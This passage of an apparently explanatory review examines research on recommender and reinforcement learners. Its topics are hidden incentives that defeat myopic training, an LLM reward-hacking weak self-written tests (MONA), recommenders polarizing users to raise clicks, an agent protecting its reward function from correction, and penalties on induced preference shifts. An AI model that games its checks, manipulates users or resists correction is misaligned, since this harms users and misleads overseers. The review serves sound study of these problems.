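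Learners trained this way often failed both tests when the population was large. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 on the prisoner's dilemma, and learners failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to include an outlier that happens to cooperate a lot, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner before the inner loop trains it to stop cooperating.

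### Time scale and correlation

Learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop judged each one on its latest reward alone. The outer loop's longer time scale therefore does not seem to fully explain the failures.

Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, because it cooperated on the previous step. The outer loop then replaces a second learner with a copy of it. On the next step the second learner earns 1/2 and the first earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the second over the first, which changes nothing because both already defect. A step later both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing the defectors with copies of cooperators. A defector does well for only one step, which isn't enough for defection to take over.

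They therefore propose two mechanisms, the longer time scale and a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it is probably in the better state. They ran a control experiment for each mechanism to separate the two.

To test the role of the time scale, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusts the learners' parameters to maximize total reward over the last $T$ steps. The learners then cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, as one would expect if the outer loop was responding to delayed consequences. The result also shows that the problem isn't limited to population-based training.

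One experiment tested the correlation without the outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was zero, and the learner chose at random 10% of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperating can therefore get the higher estimate.

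When such a learner has been cooperating for a while, a random defection earns 1/2 and raises its estimate for defecting. After enough of these, it switches to defecting. Repeated defection then lowers that estimate until cooperating looks at least as good, and the learner switches back. In 3 of 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, with the two estimates nearly equal.

In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 learners ended up mostly cooperating and the rest settled on defection. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they have no proof that it would last forever. The cooperation also depended on a contrived start. They gave the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, and fixed its starting state as cooperative. Without this kind of start, every learner defected.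 So the experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not that the failure is common.

Work on other problems supports the idea that Q-learning can behave strangely when rewards depend on the learner's own policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) finds cases of this kind in which the learner normally can't settle on any policy. It also proves that the learner can settle on a policy only if every action the policy takes is the best one given that policy. Cooperation fails this condition in the unit test, because a constant cooperator would always gain 1/2 by defecting. If the theorem carries over, the cooperating learners never settled. That fits their cooperation rates, since a learner committed to cooperation would cooperate 95% of the time, allowing for random choices.

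Games between two learners offer a parallel. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners repeatedly decide whether to put money into a shared pool, and they cooperate in cycles when the pool grows enough. They keep no memory of past play, so neither can be retaliating against the other. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also finds cooperation among Q-learners built from neural networks, but with a discount factor of 0.6, so those learners weren't short-sighted.

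### A simulated news site

To see whether the same thing could happen in a recommender, Krueger and colleagues built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step:

- The simulation draws a reader, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
- The recommender sees the reader's type and chooses an article type for the top position.
- The reader clicks on an article according to their interests.
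- That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, so showing people things they dislike drives them away.
- That type's interest in the top article rises slightly, whether or not the reader liked it.

The fourth rule changes who visits the site, and the fifth changes what visitors want. The recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained to predict clicks. Each trial had 20 of these learners, each with its own copy of the site and the same starting readers. Each of the 20 trials ran twice from matched random starting points, once with population-based training and once without. The population-based training selected among the learners every ten steps by accuracy and did not change their hyperparameters.

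With selection, accuracy improved faster. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had readers of only one type.

Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. At low accuracy, learners under selection shifted their readers less than the others did, and they shifted them more only above 60% accuracy. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive that selection reveals.

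Alternatively, the drift may be a side effect of accuracy. Selection favours accurate learners, and an accurate learner may shift its readers more simply because it gives them what they already like. Comparing learners at equal accuracy helps to rule this out, but not conclusively, because any learner becomes more accurate once a site is left with one predictable type of reader. A sharper test would select learners on simulated readers who can't change, then move them to readers who can. If they caused as much drift as learners selected on readers who can change, the drift would be a by-product of selecting for good prediction.

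The simulation assumes that articles change what people want, so it can only show how the training procedure affects the speed and size of the change. The pattern held as long as the types of reader started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main runs, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests, though Krueger and colleagues caution that the two aren't directly comparable. They suspect that if interests change too abruptly, the learners have to keep relearning their predictions and selection has less chance to exploit the shift.

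Each learner had its own readers, so it benefited from any change it caused in them. Real platforms often have many models serving the same people, so a model that made users easier to predict would also help the other models.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a method called context swapping to hide the incentive again, and it deliberately uses this kind of sharing. It trains several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, in a fixed rotation. With 100 learners and an outer loop that compares them every 10 steps, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

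With context swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma still loses 1/2, but the next learner to arrive in that copy of the environment gains 1. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so the cooperator helps a rival and hurts its own chances of being copied. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run became mostly cooperative, because a learner's current state now depended on another learner's last move and no longer matched its own habits.

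In the news simulation, swapping learners between copies of the environment had no significant effect on how fast or how far readers shifted under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuited to the problem. The copies start out identical but diverge as their readers change, so a learner that has adapted to one copy may be wrong about the next. This is a serious limitation for a recommender, because groups of real users differ from the start. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to arrange on a social network.

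### Larger models

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. There seem to be no independent replications of the news simulation and no published results from running the unit tests on a large language model.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the original paper's authors, proposes testing a language model either by explaining the game in a prompt or by training the model further on the game with a discount factor of zero. Cooperation after prompting would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on human writing may be imitating people who plan ahead. The post treats cooperation after short-sighted training as much more worrying, though it notes that a capable model might recognize the test, since the paper is probably in its training data. The tests were also designed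 to compare learning algorithms, but a finished language model already has habits from earlier training.

The closest experiment on language models is more encouraging. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases and received a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote code and received a reward if the code passed those tests. A model can cheat by writing correct tests so simple that almost any code passes, which resembles a recommender making its users easier to satisfy.

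Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with reward from the second, taught the model to use the exploit. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. When Farquhar and colleagues trained each step only on its own reward, the measured reward was lower and the code did better on those tests. Although both versions tried the exploit during training, only the ordinary one learned to rely on it. The result held across ten random seeds.

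In this experiment, short-sighted training worked on a far larger network than those in the unit tests, but it ran for only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, so a model might still carry out a longer plan because of something it learned elsewhere. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same point about language models in general. The experiment also didn't include the outer loop that defeated short-sighted training in the unit tests by repeatedly copying the best performers.

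## What is user tampering, and does a reinforcement learner discover it?

Krueger and colleagues tested learners that were supposed to be short-sighted, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their learner a long horizon and tested whether it would change its users' opinions to get more clicks later. They call this user tampering, which they define as manipulating a user's opinions, preferences or beliefs as part of a policy that increases long-term engagement. Their learner did discover the strategy, in a simulation they had designed so that tampering could increase clicks. Russell had already suggested that recommenders might do this, but Kasirzadeh and Evans knew of no earlier work that formally defined or demonstrated it. They first posted their paper in 2021 and published it in 2023.

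### Drawing the problem

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions can affect its rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain the conventions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

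The simplest diagram of a news feed contains only what the system can observe. At step $x$ the system reads its record of the user, $S_x$, and makes a recommendation, $A_x$. Both affect the next record, $S_{x+1}$, which will contain one more click if the user liked the article. The reward, $R_x$, depends on the difference between the two records. A recommendation therefore earns its reward along the path

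$$A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$$

This version can't explain Alice and Bob, the two students with identical records and different chances of clicking on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node, $\theta_x$, for the user's opinions, preferences and interests at step $x$. An arrow runs from $\theta_x$ to the next record, because opinions affect clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the user's opinions one step later, because what people read affects what they think. No arrow runs from $\theta_x$ to a decision, because the system never observes it. The new arrows create a second kind of path:

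$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

On the second path, a recommendation changes the user's opinions, the new opinions change the chance of a click on the next recommendation, and that click brings a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this path as unsafe and the first as the intended way to earn reward.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward. This means only that the agent's action can affect its reward through the variable. The agent also has an instrumental goal to influence the variable if pushing it in some direction would raise the expected reward.

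A diagram can't establish that second condition. As Everitt and colleagues point out, an arrow shows that one variable *can* depend on another, but the actual effect may be zero. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists. For example, suppose a feed offers only type A items, which the user clicks on half the time whatever happens. It has the same diagram as a feed that can teach the user to like type B.

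### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's opinions at some step. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it chooses a different action from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations couldn't affect opinions.

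Learnability depends on the users and the scoring, while exploitation depends on the policy that training produced. Kasirzadeh and Evans expect an arbitrarily capable learner to act on an instrumental goal, but they accept that a particular learner may not. Their definition of exploitation formalizes the test in which we froze the user's tastes in the two-item feed and retrained.

The definition of exploitation is broader than the everyday meaning of tampering. The user tires of type D items, for instance, and a feed that switches to type A when the click rate falls is behaving sensibly, without needing to look ahead. But if the user's tastes were frozen, the feed would keep showing D. Because the two policies differ, the feed counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it has only reacted to the user's boredom.

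Kasirzadeh and Evans also claim that tampering is "almost unavoidably learnable" for any commercially viable recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning. They reason that such a system can't plan ahead without a record of how users responded to earlier recommendations. Because recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect those responses, the unsafe path is always there. A platform could avoid it only by giving up the long horizon or by no longer rewarding engagement, for instance by scoring items with a fixed model of the user's preferences. They doubt that any commercial platform would stop rewarding engagement.

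This argument shows that recommendations *can* affect later rewards through opinions. The claim about learnability also requires showing, for each platform, that some change in opinions would bring more clicks than the best alternative.

### Tampering with the user or with the reward

Everitt and colleagues study a related problem, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In their main example, an agent in a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles hold the current rewards for a rock and for a diamond, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The settings start out wrong, so that rocks are rewarded and diamonds aren't, but visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both tiles to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

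One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Changing the tiles then gains it nothing, because that function will not count the extra reward. But if the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

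Everitt and colleagues suggest that a social media algorithm that manipulates its users' emotions to get more "likes" would be tampering with its reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. A feed's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the feed's recommendations don't change that rule. The user's opinions affect how likely a click is, so they are part of the transition function. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering a form of transition tampering.

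The difference matters when choosing a remedy. If a feed's reward function gives one point per click both today and next month, evaluating the feed's plans with its current reward function changes nothing. The feed still gets more reward by hardening a user's opinions if that produces more clicks.

The other remedies in Everitt and colleagues' paper have a related problem. They rely on the assumption that the variable they protect is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the next state. In a feed, the user's opinions directly affect the next state, because the state is a record of the user's clicks. The designers could remove this effect only by leaving the clicks out of the state, and then the system would have nothing to plan with.

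The boundary between user tampering and reward tampering is partly a matter of description. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reward tampering depends on which part of the environment the designers interpret as the reward function. If they see the user as the judge of what makes a good recommendation, changing the user looks a lot like reward tampering. But calling it that doesn't make the remedies for reward tampering work as long as the feed is still rewarded for clicks.

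### Thirty recommendations

To see whether a learner would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 political recommendations to one user. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. During training, each run drew one of five users at random, with these initial chances of clicking:

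| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Centrists' opinions never change. Left-wing and right-wing users' opinions change only when they get a recommendation from the opposing side, which multiplies their chance of clicking on posts from their own side by a "polarization factor". The factor is random, between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055, and it applies whether or not the user clicks on the recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chance of a click at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from one side.

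The learner's input doesn't include the user's type, only how many posts it has recommended from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. It was trained by Q-learning, using a table that estimates the value of every action in every state. With 30 recommendations, there are about 1.6 million states in which it has to choose. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each type of user.

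For users on the left, the policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the run, it recommended centrist and left-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans interpret this as working out what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing posts, even though these users rarely clicked them. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse for users on the right. For centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it recommended posts in proportion to their initial preferences.

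The same phases appeared with four users that the learner had not been trained on. Two were more extreme than any in the original group, and two liked both wings but had little interest in the centre. This is a limited test of generalization, because the new users changed their opinions by the same rule as the old ones.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation calls for a comparison with a learner whose recommendations can't affect opinions, but they do not appear to have trained one. They infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations, which is reasonable. If opinions were fixed, a learner that had long since found something better would have no reason to spend a quarter of the run on posts that the user clicks on 10% of the time.

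The experiment used a table instead of a neural network because table-based Q-learning provably approaches the best policy. A deep network, the type of learner an industrial system would need, might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would earn more reward. So the experiment leaves open whether a deep learner would find the tampering strategy, and whether any learner would find it if users had more than three possible opinions.

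The guarantee also assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The simulation doesn't meet this condition because, as the argument about Alice and Bob concluded, a record of clicks leaves some of that out. The result for centrists suggests that the learner fell short of the best policy. Always showing a centrist the centrist source would get 12 clicks on average, while mixing the sources in proportion to the user's preferences would get about 9.

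### What the polarizing phase is worth

For the strong-left user, the first right-wing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3, since the user clicks on it 10% of the time, compared with 40% for a left-wing post. It raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 42.2%, so the feed needs 14 of those posts to make up the loss. Polarizing this user therefore wouldn't increase total clicks in a run of fewer than 15 recommendations.

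The table below gives the expected clicks over 30 recommendations under several plans, using the average factor of 1.055.

| Plan for the strong-left user | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 30 left-wing posts | 12.0 |
| 11 right-wing posts, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 |
| 4 left-wing and 3 centrist posts, then 23 left-wing | 11.1 |
| 4 left-wing and 3 centrist posts, then 8 right-wing, then 15 left-wing | 11.9 |
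| 10 posts at random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |
| 10 posts at random, then 20 left-wing, with opinions frozen | 10.0 |

The first two plans require knowing from the start which side the user is on. Given that, the best number of right-wing posts to show is 11, which earns 23% more clicks than showing only left-wing posts.

The fourth plan is a simplified version of what the learner did. It earns 0.8 more clicks than the third, which profiles the user in the same way and then leaves their opinions alone. The best number of right-wing posts to show in the 23 recommendations left after profiling is seven or eight, which matches the quarter of the run that the learner used for them. So the learner's timing was close to ideal, but the gain was only about 7%.

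The fifth plan is Kasirzadeh and Evans's baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then always recommends from the source with the best click rate so far. The figure of 11.7 assumes that the plan identifies the user's side correctly, so the real average would be somewhat lower. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that this policy got about as much reward as the learner, which is consistent with the arithmetic. They see this as a further reason to worry, because the learner settled on the polarizing policy each time they retrained it, even though policies that don't exploit tampering offered similar reward.

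But the baseline polarizes users too. A third of its random posts come from the opposing side, and they raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.48. If opinions couldn't change, the baseline would get 10.0 clicks instead of 11.7. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it may make a handful of polarizing recommendations by chance, but those recommendations account for about 15% of its clicks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could match the learner without changing its users.

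Deliberate polarization earned little more than accidental polarization did. The evidence that the learner exploits tampering is the order of its recommendations, not the size of its reward, since a random policy would not hold back the opposing posts, show them in a block in the second quarter, and then stop. Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the learner repeatedly found the strategy, but the incentive was weak for users whose side the learner had to discover first.

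The simulation also makes it hard to learn about people without changing them. A feed that tests a new user with left-wing posts will harden the user's opinions if the user is right-wing.

### Does opposing content harden people's views?

The polarizing phase increases the recommender's reward only because seeing the other side's posts strengthens a user's attachment to their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a field experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid people to follow a bot that posted messages from the other side of politics. According to Inverse, a news site, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans and offered $11 for following the bot. For a month, it posted 24 messages a day from elected officials, opinion leaders and media figures. Republicans became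 much more conservative. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but a report by CAI, a public radio station, quotes the researchers as saying that this change wasn't statistically significant.

The simulated rule goes well beyond this result. It hardens both sides equally, although the experiment found a clear effect only among Republicans. It also raises the chance of a click, whereas Bail and colleagues measured answers to survey questions about politics. The simulated effect is very fast. Eight opposing posts raise a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side by about half, while the bot in the experiment sent about 720 messages in a month.

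Later studies mostly failed to find the effect. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak, 2022) reviews several of them. In three experiments, Guess and Coppock exposed people to information that contradicted their opinions on contentious issues, and those opinions did not become more extreme. Levy randomly assigned Facebook users to subscribe to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side did not change their policy views, but it reduced their hostility toward the opposing party.

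Casas and colleagues then designed an experiment in which a backfire should have been easy to see. For twelve days, they paid liberals to read articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation, one article every other day. In the treatment group, 505 people completed the final survey, as did 279 in the control group. The readers' positions did not become more extreme on any of the five issues in the survey, and strong partisans reacted no differently from anyone else. The people who followed the instructions most closely became more moderate on gun control. Some readers grew slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them on particular issues, but these differences disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

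Casas and colleagues did not directly replicate the Twitter experiment. They concede that six articles are much less exposure than a month of tweets from the other side's politicians, and their participants could choose which political stories to read. The source of a message may also matter. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes a survey experiment in which opposing views from experts made people's positions more polarized, while those from celebrities did not affect their willingness to change their minds. So the effect that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans may be real but limited to certain sources or people.

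*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a much larger experiment, which changed the feed itself. During the 2020 US election, it cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They saw more from the other side, but the change had no detectable effect on eight measures of their attitudes, including ideological extremity. If opposing content hardened people's views as quickly as it does in the simulation, an experiment this large would very probably have picked it up.

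*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, concludes that models based on backfire need a clear explanation of why it happens and shouldn't rely on observations alone. Without backfire, the second phase of the learned policy would lose 0.3 of a click per post for the strong-left user and gain nothing, so a good learner would go straight from profiling users to giving them what they like.

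Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to see whether a learner would exploit an effect built into its environment, and they say they were not trying to simulate polarization accurately. They found that if users' tastes respond to recommendations in a way that can increase its reward, a learner with a long horizon can discover how to exploit that response from clicks alone, without a model of the user's mind.

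Kasirzadeh and Evans's other examples of tampering don't involve backfire and are more plausible. In one, posts about a certain singer get unusually high engagement from fans, so a feed recommends them to people who have no interest in the singer, to create new fans. In another, a drinks company's advertisements feature people who have just played basketball, so the feed recommends basketball stories before showing the advertisement. Both resemble mere exposure, which has far more experimental support than backfire does, but neither example includes a measurement of how many people would become fans or how long it would take.

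Under Dean and Morgenstern's biased assimilation rule, the learner wouldn't need a polarizing phase, because the left-wing posts that a left-wing user already clicks on would also polarize them. A learner trained on users with fixed opinions would recommend the same posts, so by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition the feed would not be exploiting user tampering, even though the user's opinions would change a lot.

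## Can preference shifts be predicted before deployment and penalized?

The learner in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation exploited a rule about opinions that the researchers had written. A platform doesn't know what rule its users follow, but it has records of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose using those records to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone deploys it. They also propose training recommenders to avoid changes that the designers have no reason to trust. They tested both ideas only on simulated users.

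### Inferring tastes from choices

Most earlier simulations specify by hand how tastes change. In the software tool by Lucherini and colleagues, a user's preferences rotate toward each item the user chooses. Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network on past slates and choices. An ordinary click predictor would go straight from this history to the next choice, but their network first outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the user might have. A choice rule then combines that belief with the next slate to give a probability for each item:

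$$P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\,P(u \mid \text{history})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the next slate, $x_{t+1}$ is the item the user picks from it, and the sum runs over the possible preferences $u$. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. The training data doesn't include the preferences themselves, because no log contains them.

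The network learns only $P(u \mid \text{history})$. Carroll and colleagues assume the other factor, the probability of each choice given the preferences, using the conditional logit rule. Without an assumed choice rule, the choices don't determine the preferences. A user with tastes of 0.8 for sport and 0.2 for politics and a $\beta$ of 1 picks sport exactly as often as a user with milder tastes, 0.65 and 0.35, who follows them more closely ($\beta = 2$). Some methods learn the choice rule and the hidden state together, but the standard one assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and has a known number of dimensions, and neither is likely to be true of people.

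To forecast the effect of a recommender that no user has met, they run the network forward:

1. The new recommender picks a slate, given the user's history.
2. The network and the choice rule give a probability for each item, and the program draws a choice at random from those probabilities.
3. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history, the network updates its belief, and the process repeats.

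Averaging many such runs gives a distribution over the user's preferences at each future step.

These forecasts start from users who have spent months or years with the old recommender. If it has already pushed someone to an extreme, the forecast will miss that shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the other simulates how that user would have developed under a different recommender from the start. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts, partly because the method recovers only a user's initial preferences, not the rest of their state of mind.

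### Safe shifts

A forecast of how users' preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list some changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, instead of defining bad ones. They flag anything far from the list for closer inspection, and accept that this will also flag harmless changes that nobody thought to list.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" offers two baselines for judging changes in a user's preferences. The first is the user's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. The paper calls this "very crude", since people change their minds all the time without a recommender's help. The second is natural preference shifts, which are how the user's preferences would have changed with a recommender that picks slates at random. The ideal baseline would be a person who could see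 and digest all the available content and had full control over how their own tastes developed. No such person exists, so the paper uses the random recommender instead, because it at least removes the system's power to decide what the user sees.

They measure how far a recommender $\pi$ takes a user from a safe shift as

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

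where $x_t$ is the item that the user chooses under $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what those preferences would have been on the safe path. So $D$ compares how much the user values the chosen items with how much they would have valued the same items if their tastes had followed the safe path. Over ten items in the two-item feed, the distance from the initial preferences is 6.9 − 3.0 = 3.9 if the feed always shows B, and zero if it always shows A.

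$D$ isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be negative and it misses any preference change that doesn't affect the value of the chosen items. If a feed shows only football and the user's love of opera fades, $D$ stays at zero. It is negative when the chosen items suit the user's old tastes better than the new ones. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

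### The penalized objective

To discourage a recommender from leaving the safe paths, Carroll and colleagues subtract the distance from each baseline, multiplied by a weight, from the engagement it earns. Each distance already contains the current engagement, so the terms combine. Apart from an overall scale, the recommender then maximizes the sum over time of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1'\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2'\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

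The first term is ordinary engagement. The second is the value of the same item to the user with their initial preferences, $u_0$. The third is its value to the user with the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The weights $\nu_1'$ and $\nu_2'$ set how much the two baselines count. In the experiments both are 1, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance. In effect, the penalty therefore rewards choosing items that the user would value under all three sets of preferences.

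In the two-item feed, a random recommender shows B half the time, so the user still learns to like B, but more slowly. With equal weights, the scores are as follows.

| Ten items, judged by | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current tastes | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| The user's initial tastes | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The tastes the user would have with a random feed | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Sum | 15.0 | 15.1 |

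The penalized feed would still change the user, because doing so scores slightly higher over ten items, and this advantage grows with every further item. Without the random-feed term, A wins by 10.0 to 9.9 over ten items but loses over eleven or more. Over a long enough horizon, the gain from changing people may exceed a penalty of this kind. A higher weight would solve the problem here, since a weight of 2 on the initial-taste term alone is enough to make A the better choice at any horizon. But a designer would have to know how tastes respond in order to pick that weight.

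### The simulated test

Checking estimates of preferences requires users whose true preferences are known, so Carroll and colleagues simulated them. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer its direction is to their own. Users' initial preferences are centered near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Users choose less randomly when $\beta$ is higher, and $\beta$ depends on their preferences, with a small peak at 80° and a higher one at 270°. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users near those peaks, and the most from users near 270°. Users expect future slates to look like the most common items in the current one, and their preferences drift toward tastes that such slates would satisfy. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by showing many items of one kind.

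The training data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 2,500 of them set aside for checking. The network predicted users' preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences change. It also did well with a mistaken version of $\beta$, though larger mistakes made it worse. Mistakes about the choice rule made its predictions of choices worse, which a platform could detect because it can observe choices.

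The network also closely forecast how 1,000 users would drift with the random recommender. But this was a fairly easy test, because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. About 40% of the slates in the data were therefore the same slates whose effects the network had to forecast.

Carroll and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train recommenders, some with a discount factor of 0.99 and some myopic. They first trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users, which they call oracle training. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 users.

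| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It did this by moving users' preferences far from where they began and concentrating them in one region. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had no value. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction but much less, while under the random recommender they drifted toward the opposite attractor.

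The penalty kept preferences closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement of 5.28 is 30% below the unpenalized long-horizon system's and 8% below the plain myopic system's. A company that had adopted reinforcement learning to beat its myopic system would have little reason to keep the penalized version.

The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize this sum, so the score of 16.05 shows only that the training succeeded. The evidence that users were better off comes from plots in which their preferences look less distorted. Oddly, the best-scoring recommender's items were on average worth more by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28).

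The penalized myopic system did better than the plain myopic one on every measure, including engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of penalized myopic systems "somewhat arbitrary", so this result may not hold in other settings.

A platform couldn't responsibly train an untested long-horizon recommender on its users, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with the learned network in place of the users. They scored each long-horizon recommender twice, once with the true preferences and once with the network's estimates.

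| Long-horizon recommender | True engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on the simulated users | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the learned network | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned network | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the network reduced the penalized recommender's performance very little, and the estimates ranked penalized above unpenalized in both cases, as the true scores did. But the network overestimated the scores of both unpenalized recommenders, by 2.6 and 3.8 points, and slightly underestimated those of the penalized ones. The overestimates probably arose because the unpenalized recommenders pushed users into regions that the historical data barely covers. A recommender that trains on the network can also benefit from the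 network's errors. A platform relying on these estimates would have chosen the right recommender but underestimated the damage the wrong one would do.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the test's limits. They chose an environment that would reward reinforcement learning for manipulation, and they note that not every real setting will be like that. The test required a known choice rule and included no real users, whose tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world and would take much more varied data to model. The simulated users must also pick something from every slate, so they can't leave when dissatisfied. The researchers say an extra "choose nothing" option would fix this, but they didn't include one.

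### Is a random feed natural?

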